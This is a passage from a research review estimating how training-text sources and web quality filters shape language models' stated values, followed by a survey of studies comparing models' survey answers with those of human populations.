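| arXiv | 0.86% | 80% | 0.2 points |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 80% | 0.01 points |

Together these sources raise men's share from 60% to about 63.6% and their representation ratio from 1.20 to 1.27. Wikipedia contributes almost nothing to this increase. Even if women had written all the rest of the mixture, Wikipedia's editors would raise men's share by less than 0.04 percentage points.

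The academic PDFs deserve more attention than they usually get in discussions of training data. They make up 13.6% of the mixture, over 300 times Wikipedia's share, so even a ten-point gap between their authors and everyone else has two-thirds of the effect of the much larger gap in code.

The biggest uncertainty is about ordinary web pages. If men wrote 57% or 63% of them rather than 60%, the total would change by about 2.3 points, which is more than the effect of code.

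The estimate also counts every token equally, whatever it is about. Code has the largest effect in the table but contains very few opinions about politics, religion or family life. The 2.1 points from code may therefore affect a model's answers to survey questions less than the 1.4 points from academic writing, which includes the social sciences and humanities.

### What the estimate leaves out

The model trains on more Wikipedia text than Wikipedia's direct share suggests, because other websites copy its articles. Ettinger and colleagues removed most duplicates from their web data. Exact copies had made up 67% of the documents, and near-copies 23% of what remained.

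Some copies will have survived, though. To make the search for near-copies manageable, the developers split the documents into 32 groups and searched each group separately, so slightly different versions of the same Wikipedia article could remain in several groups. The search also misses pages that paraphrase Wikipedia, since they share its facts and emphasis but not its wording.

It is unclear how much of the web text comes from Wikipedia in these ways. If it were 1%, the mixture would contain about 45 billion such tokens, 18 times as many as Wikipedia supplies directly. Wikipedia's effect on men's share would then rise from 0.01 points to about 0.16, which is still small for the mixture as a whole. Copying may matter more for particular facts and phrases, which a model can learn from a modest number of appearances.

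The estimate counts repeated copies of text in full. Research that Chen and colleagues cite found that training on the same data up to four times works almost as well as training on new data. GitHub code has a factor of 3.0, so by that standard its repeated copies should count almost fully. If they were not counted at all, code would make up about 2.4% of the mixture, and its effect on men's share would fall from 2.1 points to about 0.7.

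Walsh and colleagues tested repetition on a small scale in midtraining. They gave a partly trained model a short run of further training on data that included about 200 million tokens of mathematics, then tried the same run with two and four copies of the mathematics. The model's score on school mathematics problems was 28.5% before the run, and afterwards 63.5% with one copy, 66.0% with two and 65.0% with four. Repeating the mathematics clearly raised the score much less than introducing it did. The test had only 200 questions, so the difference between two and four copies is two questions.

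All of this evidence is about prediction or problem-solving. A model may need more examples to learn how to solve an equation than to learn that a community dislikes a politician, or it may need fewer. The effect of a source also may not rise smoothly with its share of the mixture. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), which used models of up to a billion parameters, reports that changing a mixture's proportions can abruptly change the knowledge a model acquires. Doubling a source's weight could therefore have no visible effect at one starting share and a large effect at another.

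The estimate covers pretraining only, and text from the end of training may have more influence than its volume suggests. Midtraining supplies less than 2% of Olmo 3's training text. Yet when Ettinger and colleagues compared two experimental midtraining mixtures, the model trained on the one heavy in general questions scored 27.5 in mathematics, while the model trained on the one heavy in mathematics, code and reasoning scored 60.8. The second mixture lowered scores on multiple-choice questions outside science and mathematics from 78.1 to 69.6.

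These effects may be so large because little or no later training overwrites what the model learns at this stage. But developers also reduce the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the model, to zero during midtraining, so texts seen later change the model less.

Lowering the learning rate improves a model's scores by itself, which makes it easy to overestimate the effect of the text. When Walsh and colleagues lowered the rate but kept the ordinary pretraining mixture, the average on a set of multiple-choice tests rose from 69.6 to 74.0. Their best special mixtures reached only 75.7, so most of the gain on those tests came from the learning rate. In mathematics, however, the ordinary mixture left the score almost unchanged, going from 28.5% to 27.0%, while a mixture with added mathematics raised it to 52.0%.

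These experiments show that the choice of text used late in training can matter a lot for a skill that developers target. They don't show that the same text would have done less earlier, because nobody gave it to an otherwise identical model at the start. Much of the mathematics also closely resembled the test questions, whereas Reddit threads don't closely resemble the questions in a values survey.

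Another possible sign of influence is memorisation. Ettinger and colleagues cite earlier studies suggesting that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether outsiders can tell which texts OLMo 2 learned from, using methods that score a text by the probabilities the model gives its words. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, one of the best methods averaged 0.59 for pretraining text, 0.78 for midtraining text and 0.67 for post-training text.

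The peak in midtraining is weak evidence that a text has more influence just because it appears late in training. Post-training comes even later, yet its text was harder to detect. The researchers attribute the peak to the type of text, because curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than anything else.

The authorship formula can account for text seen late in training by giving each midtraining token extra weight. With equal weights, the questions made from Reddit are about 0.1% of the text in Olmo 3's pretraining and midtraining. If each midtraining token counted as ten pretraining tokens, their share would be about 0.9%. No experiment has measured the right multiplier for opinions, and it may well differ from the one for mathematics.

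## How quality filters favour text that resembles these sources

Developers discard most of the web pages they collect. They usually decide which to keep with a quality classifier, which scores pages by their similarity to chosen examples. Many of those examples have come from Wikipedia, or from posts and links that Reddit users upvoted, so a community can shape a corpus that contains almost none of its own writing. The filters clearly change which subjects and occupations appear in a model's training data, but nobody seems to have measured their effect on the model's values.

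### How a quality classifier works

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Collect positive examples, which are documents the developers consider good.
2. Take an equal number of ordinary web pages as negative examples.
3. Convert each document into a list of numbers that reflects its wording, and train a small classifier to tell the two sets apart.
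4. Give every page in the pool a score between 0 and 1 for how much it looks like a positive example.
5. Keep the highest-scoring pages, such as the top 10%, and drop the rest.

Some developers replace the last step with a graded rule that repeats the highest-rated pages several times. None of the steps checks whether the claims on a page are true.

If the classifier works perfectly, the score of a page $x$ is

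$$s(x)=\frac{p_+(x)}{p_+(x)+p_-(x)}$$

where $p_+(x)$ is how common such pages are among the positive examples and $p_-(x)$ is how common they are among the negative ones. Suppose news reports make up 30% of the positive examples and 15% of ordinary web pages, while step-by-step explanations make up 10% and 1%. The news reports score 0.67 and the explanations 0.91, even though the positive examples contain three times as many news reports.

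A high score therefore means that a page has the features that distinguish the examples from the ordinary web, but the page may not resemble a typical example. Nait Saada and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models on text filtered more and more strictly. The models generally got better at answering school science questions. But with most sets of positive examples, very strict filtering made them worse at predicting the examples themselves, and with two sets they were worse at this than a model trained on unfiltered text. The models kept improving only on the examples least like the rest of the web. A filter based on Wikipedia probably spreads Wikipedia's impersonal tone and common subjects more than other features of its editors' writing.

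### Whose text serves as the example

For GPT-2, OpenAI collected pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three upvotes, so it needed no classifier. It then used that collection as part of the positive examples for GPT-3's classifier. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) lists the examples used for several early filters, and the table adds two later filters.

| Model or dataset | Positive examples | Use of the scores |
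|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | Higher-scoring pages had a better chance of selection |
| The Pile | Pages linked from Reddit | Higher-scoring pages had a better chance of selection |
| LLaMA | Pages that Wikipedia cites as references | Developers dropped pages unlike the references |
| DCLM | Posts from "Explain Like I'm Five" and synthetic instructions | Developers kept the top 10% |
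| Olmo 3 | The same two kinds of text, plus chatbot conversations | Developers repeated the best pages and dropped the worst |

In the first three rows, Reddit's voters and Wikipedia's editors mostly chose text that other people had written. For example, a journalist wrote the news article that serves as a model of good prose, but a Wikipedia editor selected it by citing it.

DCLM is an open project for comparing ways of choosing training data. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained models of about 7 billion parameters that differed only in the filter applied to their web data. They averaged results from 22 tests on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The model whose filter was based on "Explain Like I'm Five" and synthetic instructions scored 41.0, compared with 37.5 for examples like those used for GPT-3's filter, 35.7 for Wikipedia alone and 34.7 for pages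 linked from Reddit.

The winning classifier was trained on only about 200,000 positive examples, and it helped select text from a collection that began with 200 billion documents. The Reddit posts among the examples had high scores, so voters also influenced the selection. Li and colleagues chose these examples because the resulting models did well on tests, and did not consider the opinions of the people who wrote or voted for them.

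In another experiment, with smaller models, Li and colleagues replaced a third of the web text with Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange, arXiv and GitHub. This raised the average score by 1.4 to 2.2 points when the web text had been selected with weaker filters, but lowered it by 1.6 points when it had been selected with their own. A good filter may therefore make developers less likely to include these sources directly, which would reduce the weight of a community's own writing even as the filter favours web text by similar people. The result doesn't apply to programming and mathematics, where Li and colleagues say their models were weaker and would benefit from specialised data.

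Olmo 3's pretraining mixture has no separate Reddit source, but its quality classifier was trained partly on posts from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". It was also trained on two collections of chatbot conversations: UltraChat, which language models wrote, and WildChat, which contains real people's exchanges with ChatGPT. OpenAI's models therefore wrote much of the text that defines quality for Olmo 3, and their style came partly from post-training.

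### Filters that rate educational value

Instead of choosing examples, developers can ask a language model which pages are good. Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *QuRating*, showed GPT-3.5 pairs of texts and asked which had more educational value, for instance because it contained clear explanations or step-by-step reasoning. They also asked about writing style, facts and trivia, and the expertise a reader would need. For each question they collected judgements on 250,000 pairs, then trained a smaller model to give every text a rating $s$ that fits them:

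$$P(B\text{ beats }A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_B-s_A)}}$$

A text rated one point higher than another should be preferred in 73% of comparisons between them. Wettig and colleagues then rescaled the ratings to have a standard deviation of 1 and sampled pages with probability proportional to $e^{s/\tau}$, where $s$ is a page's rescaled rating. They got their best results with $\tau=2$, which makes a page two standard deviations above average 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as an average one. This favours highly rated pages much less strongly than keeping only the top 10%.

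Models trained on text chosen for educational value averaged 46.7 on ten tests, compared with 44.9 for models trained on text chosen at random. The models trained on random text needed 50% more of it to reach about the same score. Models trained on pages chosen for their similarity to Wikipedia, using a different method, averaged 42.9, lower than random selection. Results like these help explain why newer recipes rely less on Wikipedia as a standard.

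A rating of educational value still reflects somebody's judgement. Wettig and three colleagues wrote the question and checked GPT-3.5 against their own preferences, which it matched in over 97% of clear-cut cases. For the many pages that are not clear-cut, the ratings depend on the model. The researchers noticed that it sometimes rated pages highly that were merely about schools or universities. It also favoured English over other languages, although they had told it to ignore language.

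The best-known dataset of this type is FineWeb-Edu, whose classifier was trained on a language model's ratings of educational value. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) tested this classifier by rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia and scoring both versions. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, with increases in all 26 subject areas. The content stayed much the same, so the increase must have come from style alone. Developers usually keep pages that score at least 3, so a gain of 0.3 would change the outcome only for pages just below that threshold. The other classifiers in the test were more sensitive to the rewriting than FineWeb-Edu's.

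### How Olmo 3 repeats high-scoring pages

Olmo 3's developers divided the web text in each of 24 topics into 20 tiers by quality score. The topic weights, which favour science and software, determined how much text each topic should supply. For each topic, the developers then used a curve to set the number of copies of each tier.

In the developers' illustrative curve, the lowest 40% of pages get no copies and the top 5% get seven each. If pages were equally long and the 55% in between averaged one copy each, the top 5% would supply 39% of the topic's text in the mixture (35 of every 90 pages). The developers found that this kind of rule worked better than keeping a single copy of every page above a cut-off.

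The topic weights, not the classifier, increase software's share of the data at the expense of fashion, since pages are compared only with others on the same topic. The classifier can still affect whose pages are repeated within a topic, and the developers did not separate pages by format. Because the positive examples contain many questions and answers, a question-and-answer page about parenting might get several copies while a parent's diary gets none.

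### Whose pages the filters keep

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's classifier from OpenAI's description and used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Schools in richer, more educated and more urban areas had higher average scores, as did larger schools.

Each effect was small. A 17-percentage-point increase in the share of adults with degrees went with one extra point on a 100-point scale, as did a doubling of home values. But combined, the estimates imply that a school in a fully urban county, where 60% of local adults have degrees and a typical home costs $500,000, would score about 11 points more than one in a fully rural county where 20% have degrees and a typical home costs $125,000. All the characteristics together explained only 14% of the differences between schools.

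When a further analysis included the 2016 vote, schools scored about 1.1 points lower for every 10 percentage points more of their county's vote that went to Republicans, and home values and rural location no longer had a significant effect. Gururangan and colleagues think wealth and geography are the more plausible causes. Their data can't show whether this is right, because rural counties tend to vote Republican, and the county's adults cast the votes while the writers are teenagers.

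The scores were a poor guide to other kinds of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets had about the same distribution of scores, and a false story claiming that Germany was starving unvaccinated people scored 0.93 out of 1. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than Pulitzer-winning non-fiction, and even lower than amateur fan fiction. The filter had no general ability to detect accuracy, so accuracy probably doesn't explain why it favoured newspapers from educated areas.

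**Occupations and regions.** Lucy and colleagues studied adults and a much wider range of writing. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, extracted the owners' occupations and locations from that page, and applied ten filters to another page from each site. The table shows results for four quality classifiers. "Kept" is the share of an occupation's pages that scored in the top 10% of all pages, and "removed" is the share that scored in the bottom 10%. A filter that treated occupations alike would give 10% in every cell.

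| Positive examples | Occupation most often kept | Occupation most often removed |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | News correspondents (38%) | Home inspectors (33%) |
| Pages linked from Reddit | Game developers (43%) | Home inspectors (31%) |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia | News correspondents (32%) | Quilters (25%) |
| Wikipedia articles | Laureates (35%) | Wedding planners (21%) |

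In these examples, Reddit's links favour people who make games, and Wikipedia favours the kind of people notable enough to have a Wikipedia article.

The fifth quality filter measures how predictable a page is to a model trained on Wikipedia, and it removed jewellery designers' pages most often (17%). The sixth, a set of rules about length, symbols and repetition that DeepMind used for Gopher, removed 42% of jewellery designers' pages but only 16% of counsellors'. The other four filters are meant to remove pages that aren't in English. Two of them removed lighting designers' pages most often, one removed production designers' pages most often, and one removed laureates' pages most often. Many low-scoring pages came from shops or had probably relied on pictures, so they contained little ordinary prose.

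Several filters also gave low scores to pages from Asia. Gopher's rules removed 31% of pages from East Asia and 26% of those from Northern Europe. One language filter removed East Asian pages 2.4 times as often as Northern European ones, partly because many East Asian pages mix English with another language. Lucy and colleagues found no significant link between the scores of a country's pages and its economic output, but pages by people in less prestigious occupations tended to score slightly lower.

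Quality filters may disadvantage small businesses more than private individuals. Lucy and colleagues found that nearly all the filters favoured individuals over organisations, even among sites on the same topic. They had expected the opposite because organisations can pay for editing. About three-quarters of the websites belonged to organisations, however, and the data did not include people who write only on social media.

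Wettig and colleagues applied QuRating to the same websites, selecting 10% of the pages. When they selected for educational value, they kept 18% of pathologists' pages but 6% of bands'. When they selected for required expertise, they kept 22% of postdoctoral fellows' pages and 6% of pages by women who called themselves "mommy". Differences between regions were small, and the results were somewhat more balanced than for the older filters. The results became much less balanced when they took only the highest-rated pages instead of sampling.

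In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested how 16 automated filters treat African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove web pages in this variety than pages in the English associated with white Americans. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good text, although one might expect encyclopedic filters to be the harshest.

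African American Language made up about 0.03% of documents in the web dataset FineWeb but only 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, the version filtered for educational value, a fall of about 97%. The exact figures are uncertain because Deas and colleagues identified the documents with a classifier trained on tweets. When native speakers checked a sample from another dataset, they found features of the variety in fewer than half of the texts. They also judged that about half of those texts were unlikely to be by a native speaker, so even an accurate count of documents in the variety would not show how many authors were Black.

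Toxicity filters have a different bias, related to which people a text mentions. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined sentences that at least one of four such filters had flagged. A common list of sexual words accounted for 77% of the flagged sentences that mentioned transgender people, compared with 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Two student annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged sentences they read. The list can flag both a hostile sentence about transgender people and a memoir by a transgender author, so these figures don't show whose writing the filters remove.

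### Topic or author?

A quality classifier scores a page only on its text, so an author's background can affect the score only through the subject they choose and the way they write about it. The evidence suggests that the subject has the larger effect.

Gururangan and colleagues scored 10,000 opinion articles from the school newspapers. Articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Articles that used "I", "we" or "you" scored 5 points lower. The gaps between topics are much larger than the 11-point gap between the very different areas compared above. That comparison did not account for topic, so articles from richer areas may have scored higher partly because students there wrote more about national politics.

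Gururangan and colleagues also ran the classifier on 12,100 essays from an English exam, where the examiners set the topic. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate scored 0.74 on average, while essays on whether to travel in a guided group scored 0.05. The classifier's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks.

The websites Lucy and colleagues studied show the same pattern. When they analysed topic, region and type of owner together, many topics affected scores more than the other traits did, especially for the quality classifiers. Pages from favoured occupations scored even higher when they used more of the occupation's vocabulary, while pages from the least favoured occupations scored the same or lower when they did so. A home inspector's blog about video games would probably score well. The language filters were an exception, since they still scored pages from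 Asia lowest after the analysis accounted for topic.

*Organize the Web* (2025) measured how much of a filter's benefit comes from its choice of topics and formats. The researchers ignored quality scores and selected pages to match the mix of topics and formats that a filter had produced. This reproduced 73% and 84% of the improvement from FineWeb-Edu's filter on two measures of test performance, but only 56% and 35% of the improvement from DCLM's. So more of the benefit of DCLM's classifier, which is the more similar of the two to Olmo 3's, comes from choosing among pages with the same topic and format.

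For counting authors, it makes no difference why a filter keeps a page. If group $g$ wrote a share $a_g$ of the pool, and the filter keeps a fraction $k_g$ of the group's text and a fraction $k$ of all text, then the group's share afterwards is

$$a'_g=a_g\,\frac{k_g}{k}$$

Suppose men wrote 60% of the text in a pool of web pages, and a filter kept 11% of their text but 8.5% of women's. The filter would keep 10% of the pool, and men's share of the remaining text would be 66%. Web pages make up 76% of Olmo 3's mixture, so a change of that size would add about 4.6 points to men's share of the whole mixture, more than twice the estimated effect of all the GitHub code. Nobody seems to have measured $k_g$ for men and women. Lucy and colleagues left out gender and race because few "about" pages state them.

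A filter's effect on the balance of values depends heavily on why it favours some pages. Keeping more pages about software increases programmers' share of the text but adds little about religion or abortion. The balance of opinion could change directly if a filter kept newspaper columns about abortion and dropped personal posts on the subject. Researchers would have to compare the opinions in kept and discarded pages on the same topic to find out whether this happens, and none of these studies seems to have done so.

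### Effects on trained models

The closest evidence from a trained model comes from *SLAyiNG* (2025), which tested whether a one-billion-parameter model's ability to predict queer slang was related to the scores that filters gave to examples of it. The model did worse on terms that the quality filter scored low, while toxicity scores had no significant relationship with its performance. The correlation could mean that quality filters had removed the slang from the model's training text, but it could also have arisen without any removal, because unusual writing is both harder to predict and more likely to get a low score.

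In 2024, Wettig and colleagues wrote that the impact of such selection on models "is not well documented yet", and no later study seems to have measured its effect on the values expressed in models' answers. Li and colleagues used 53 tests of knowledge, reasoning and similar skills, and acknowledge that the tests don't cover fairness or safety. Their models would suit a first experiment, though, because several differ only in the classifier's positive examples. If answers to the same survey differed between the model trained on text chosen to resemble Wikipedia and the one trained on text chosen to resemble "Explain Like I'm Five", the choice of examples would be the likely cause.

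## Whose survey answers models' stated values resemble

Models' survey answers tend to be closest to those of well-educated, well-off and less religious people in Western countries. Many Wikipedia editors, programmers and scientists fit that description, but so do millions of people who have never written for the heavily weighted sources. Many commercial models also give combinations of answers that few people anywhere would give, which is hard to explain if a model simply averages the views of the people who wrote its training text.

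### How researchers survey a model

Researchers take a question that people have already answered, such as whether divorce can be justified, and send it to a model with the same answer options. A model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so its answer can change between runs. Some researchers therefore ask many times and record how often each option comes up. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, collected as many answers from each model as the World Values Survey had respondents in each country. Others ask the model for the percentages directly, or read the probability it assigns to each option.

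The next step is to measure how far the model's answers are from each group's. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, use a score that takes the order of the options into account. For a question with $N$ options it is

$$A=1-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\left|F_m(k)-F_h(k)\right|$$

Here $F_m(k)$ is the share of the model's answers that fall on option $k$ or an earlier one, and $F_h(k)$ is the same share for people. A score of 1 means the two distributions are identical, and 0 means all the model's answers fall at one end of the scale and all the people's answers at the other.

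Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 times whether it agrees with a statement, and compares the results with two countries:

| | Strongly agree | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0% | – |
| Country A | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 0.87 |
| Country B | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 0.45 |

For Country A, the running totals differ from the model's by 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05, which add up to 0.40. The score for this question is therefore 1 − 0.40/3, or about 0.87. Researchers then average the scores over all the questions.

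A model can easily get a fairly high score. One that answered "agree" every time would still score 0.75 with Country A and 0.60 with Country B, because a middling answer is never far from anyone's. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten models with respondents to the European Social Survey, and the two with the highest scores, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, also tended to choose the midpoint of the scale. Comparing one model's scores for different groups of people is therefore safer than comparing the scores of different models.

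### Which countries the answers resemble

Later research has followed the approach of two studies from 2023. Durmus and colleagues built GlobalOpinionQA from World Values Survey and Pew questions and compared the answers of one of Anthropic's Claude models with those of people in many countries. Liu and colleagues recount that translating the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish did not bring the model's answers closer to those of people who speak these languages. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), "Which Humans?" by Atari and colleagues compared 1,000 GPT-3.5 answers per question with people's answers in 65 nations. The model's answers were most like those from countries culturally similar to the United States. Developers have long since replaced the models used in both studies.

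Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3, BLOOM and Qwen. For each model, they ranked countries by how closely people's survey answers matched the model's, then compared that ranking with rankings on the five WEIRD traits. For GPT-3.5, the rank correlation was 0.42 with political rights, 0.28 with being Western and 0.17 with income. A correlation of 0.42 means that in about 71% of pairs of countries, the one with more political rights gave answers more like the model's. For income the figure is about 59%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

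BLOOM, trained on 46 languages, had the weakest correlations with being Western (0.11) and with income (0.15). Its wider training text may be the reason. But a weaker model that misreads more questions would also give scattered answers that favour no particular country, and the correlations can't distinguish between these explanations.

Some of this resemblance comes from questions on which few readers would want a model to be neutral. GPT-3.5 answered that it is never justified for a man to beat his wife. 91% of New Zealanders gave the same answer, compared with 23% of people in Tajikistan.

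Liu and colleagues used newer models and 144 questions from the survey's latest complete round, which covered 66 countries. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.86. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.90 with the United States, 0.89 with Chile, and 0.79 with both Egypt and Myanmar. The 0.11 gap between the United States and the lower two countries is about a third of a step on a four-option question. DeepSeek-R1 also scored unexpectedly high with Slovakia and Mongolia, so the amount of text in a country's language can't fully explain the scores.

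Every country differs somewhat from the world average, so Liu and colleagues also calculated how well the average of all countries' answers matched each country's own. DeepSeek-R1 matched the United States about as well as this average did. It matched some other developed countries better than the average did, but it matched most countries worse.

GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 also came closer to the latest round of the survey than to the two before it, on 75 questions included in all three rounds. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because recent text is more plentiful and the people who rate models' answers are our contemporaries. A simpler possibility is that the models are more liberal than the respondents in any of the three rounds. If opinion in these countries has been moving in a liberal direction, such models would be closest to the newest round regardless of when their training text was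 written.

**Chinese models.** *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave ten American and ten Chinese models 19 World Values Survey questions about which actions can be justified. It compared their answers with those of 2,357 Americans and 2,808 Chinese people on a similarity scale from −1 to 1. The models' answers were closer to the Americans' by about 0.30, and this gap was only about 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was a Chinese national, also made little difference.

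The models rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment and wrongly claiming government benefits as less justifiable. Haslett and colleagues suggest that the causes may include English training text, training on the output of American models, and post-training that rewards harmlessness, but their data can't separate these. The study also compared the models with only two nationalities, so a model whose answers resembled those of Swedes would have counted as American.

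### Which people within a country

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) provides direct evidence that models do not answer like typical Americans either. Kirgis gave 21 models 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour that a representative sample of Americans had already rated. The questionnaire is based on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral intuitions into care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For example, a boy laughing at an amputee violates care, and an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year violates loyalty.

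The models ranked the described offences in roughly the same order of seriousness as people did. However, they rated offences against care, fairness and liberty as more serious than people did, and offences against loyalty, authority and sanctity as less serious. This pattern is typical of liberals in the United States. At most companies, the larger and more capable models differed more from the public than the smaller ones did. Kirgis calls the results preliminary because they rest on one questionnaire and one sample of people, who answered about ten years before the models did.

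Wightman and colleagues looked at many more traits. They asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral 47 questions, 20 times each, and compared each model's most common answer with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. The table shows the average score differences between some of the groups.

| Closer to the models | Further from the models | Difference |
|---|---|---|
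| Sweden | Bulgaria | 0.090 |
| Protestants | Muslims | 0.051 |
| People most comfortable on their income | People least comfortable | 0.039 |
| Women | Men | 0.010 |

People with more education were also closer to the models, with a jump from master's degrees to doctorates. Religious people were further from the models than non-religious people. All of these differences are small in absolute terms. On a question with five options, one step equals 0.2 on this scale, so Swedes were closer than Bulgarians by a little under half a step per question, and women were closer than men by a twentieth of a step.

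A person's country predicted how closely their survey answers matched a model's at least as well as all 15 social traits together. The differences between countries also barely changed when Wightman and colleagues reweighted each sample to have the same mix of education, income, religion and other traits. So Swedes are not closer to the models merely because more of them are educated or secular. Likewise, an author's education and income would not be enough to predict how closely a model matches their values.

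### A profile that few people hold

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison. It asked 106 models 242 World Values Survey questions, each in 625 imagined situations, for about 150,000 queries per model. It then converted the models' answers, and those of about 95,000 people, into scores for the ten basic values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which include security, tradition, achievement and stimulation (a liking for novelty and excitement).

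The people fell into five groups, which Zhang and colleagues named. For 22 of the models, the study lists the group with the nearest average profile.

| Group | Share of people | Closed models nearest to it | Open models nearest to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious Idealist | 37.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Quiet Conformist | 24.4% | 0 | 6 |
| Conventional Authority | 14.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Driven Achiever | 13.7% | 0 | 0 |
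| Dynamic Challenger | 10.5% | 9 | 1 |

Nine of the twelve models that the study counts as closed were nearest to the rarest group, whose members score very high on stimulation, power and self-direction. Most of the twelve are available only through a company's service, but one is from DeepSeek, which lets anyone download its models. No model was nearest to the most common group.

Most models were further from every country than the two most different countries were from each other, so even the nearest country was not a close match. Of 21 representative models, 11 were also more uniform than people, varying less across the 625 situations than the people of any country varied among themselves.

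These results are strong evidence against the idea that a model averages its authors' values. If a model's profile were a weighted average of countries' profiles, it would lie among them, so whatever the weights, it could not be further from every country than the countries are from each other. Giving Americans ten times the weight of everyone else would move the average towards the United States, but never beyond it. Most of the models lie outside the range of any such average, and over 90% of the squared gap comes from the position of their average answers rather than from their smaller spread.

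The people who wrote the training text could still be the source of the profile. They might be very unusual within their own countries, in which case their average could lie far from every national average. Or the model might exaggerate their majority views. Suppose 60% of these writers give the liberal answer to each of ten unrelated questions. A model that always gave the more common answer would give the liberal answer to all ten, but only about 0.6% of the writers would do so ($0.6^{10}$), so the model's profile would be rare even among the people whose text produced it.

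*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) also found that models exaggerate how well a person's answer to one question predicts their answer to another, which in people it does only loosely. The models could match people's average answer to each question, but the links between their answers were too strong. On the paper's measure of these links, models differed from human populations by 1.1 to 2.1, while human populations differed from each other by 0.64 to 0.95.

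The tight cluster does not include every commercial model. Six of the nine closed models nearest to the rarest group are from OpenAI, so they are hardly independent. Gemini 2.5 Pro was at a distance of 1.51 from the average person and ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 was at a distance of 0.54, so the two models must be at least 0.97 apart, nearly twice the average distance between people (0.53). Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were nearest to different groups.

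Some uniformity within each model is expected, because a model is more like one respondent than a nation, and one person questioned 625 times would also vary less than a country does. However, the models were given imagined situations and the people were not. These situations should have made the models' answers more varied, but they may also have shifted the average.

The names of the values also need caution, because Zhang and colleagues decided which of the 242 questions count for or against each value, and some values may depend on very few questions. In their results for two small models, every figure for stimulation is a multiple of one-eighth, which would be expected if only one or two questions measured it. Stimulation is also the value on which the rarest group scores highest. The evidence that many models' answers are far from ordinary people's is therefore considerably better than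 the evidence that their answers favor excitement and power.

### How far to trust the answers

These studies provide the least evidence on the most divisive subjects, because some models decline to answer questions about them. In Wightman and colleagues' study, refusals or unusable answers ranged from 0.8% for Mistral Large to 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. They had to drop eight questions, mostly on controversial topics or particular institutions, to compare all ten models on the same set. Haslett and colleagues told models to reply only with a number, but five of the twenty still refused at least one of the 19 questions every time, such as the one on abortion, so the main comparison excluded them.

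Models also differ in how consistently they answer. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer in all 20 runs to 77% of the questions, while DeepSeek V4 did so for 15%. Wightman and colleagues found similar patterns between groups when they took this variation into account.

Changing the order of the answer options hardly affects which countries a model resembles. When Liu and colleagues shuffled them, each model's country scores correlated with the original scores at 0.966 or higher. Another concern is that models may have seen the World Values Survey's questions and published results in training. Partly for this reason, Wightman and colleagues used the European Social Survey, and they still found models closer to richer, more educated and more Western populations.

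In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 101 World Values Survey questions with different instructions. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, GPT-5.4's own answers were on average 0.343 away from those of people in the countries tested. Telling it to answer as a person from the country reduced the distance to 0.313, and asking it to predict such a person's answer reduced it to 0.270. GPT-5.4 can therefore predict other people's values better than its own answers suggest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved much less, from 0.312 to 0.293.

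This complicates Liu and colleagues' results, because asking models for percentages and showing them five examples encourages them to predict what people think. The difference in method may also explain why the two studies found different effects of language. In Liu and colleagues' study, asking in Chinese raised GPT-5's score with China from 0.835 to 0.860. When Wedgwood and colleagues asked for a single answer and did not name a country, switching to another language moved three of the four models' answers slightly further from those of people who speak it.

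People rarely give a model a bare survey question, and its stated values can change with what it is writing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no such task. In one experiment, the models chose between countries, for instance on which has the more interesting culture. Their choices differed significantly in 37% of the comparisons between tasks. The researchers also tested one of the models with reworded questions and different amounts of randomness. Its choices differed significantly in 37% of comparisons between tasks, 10% between wordings and 5% between levels of randomness.

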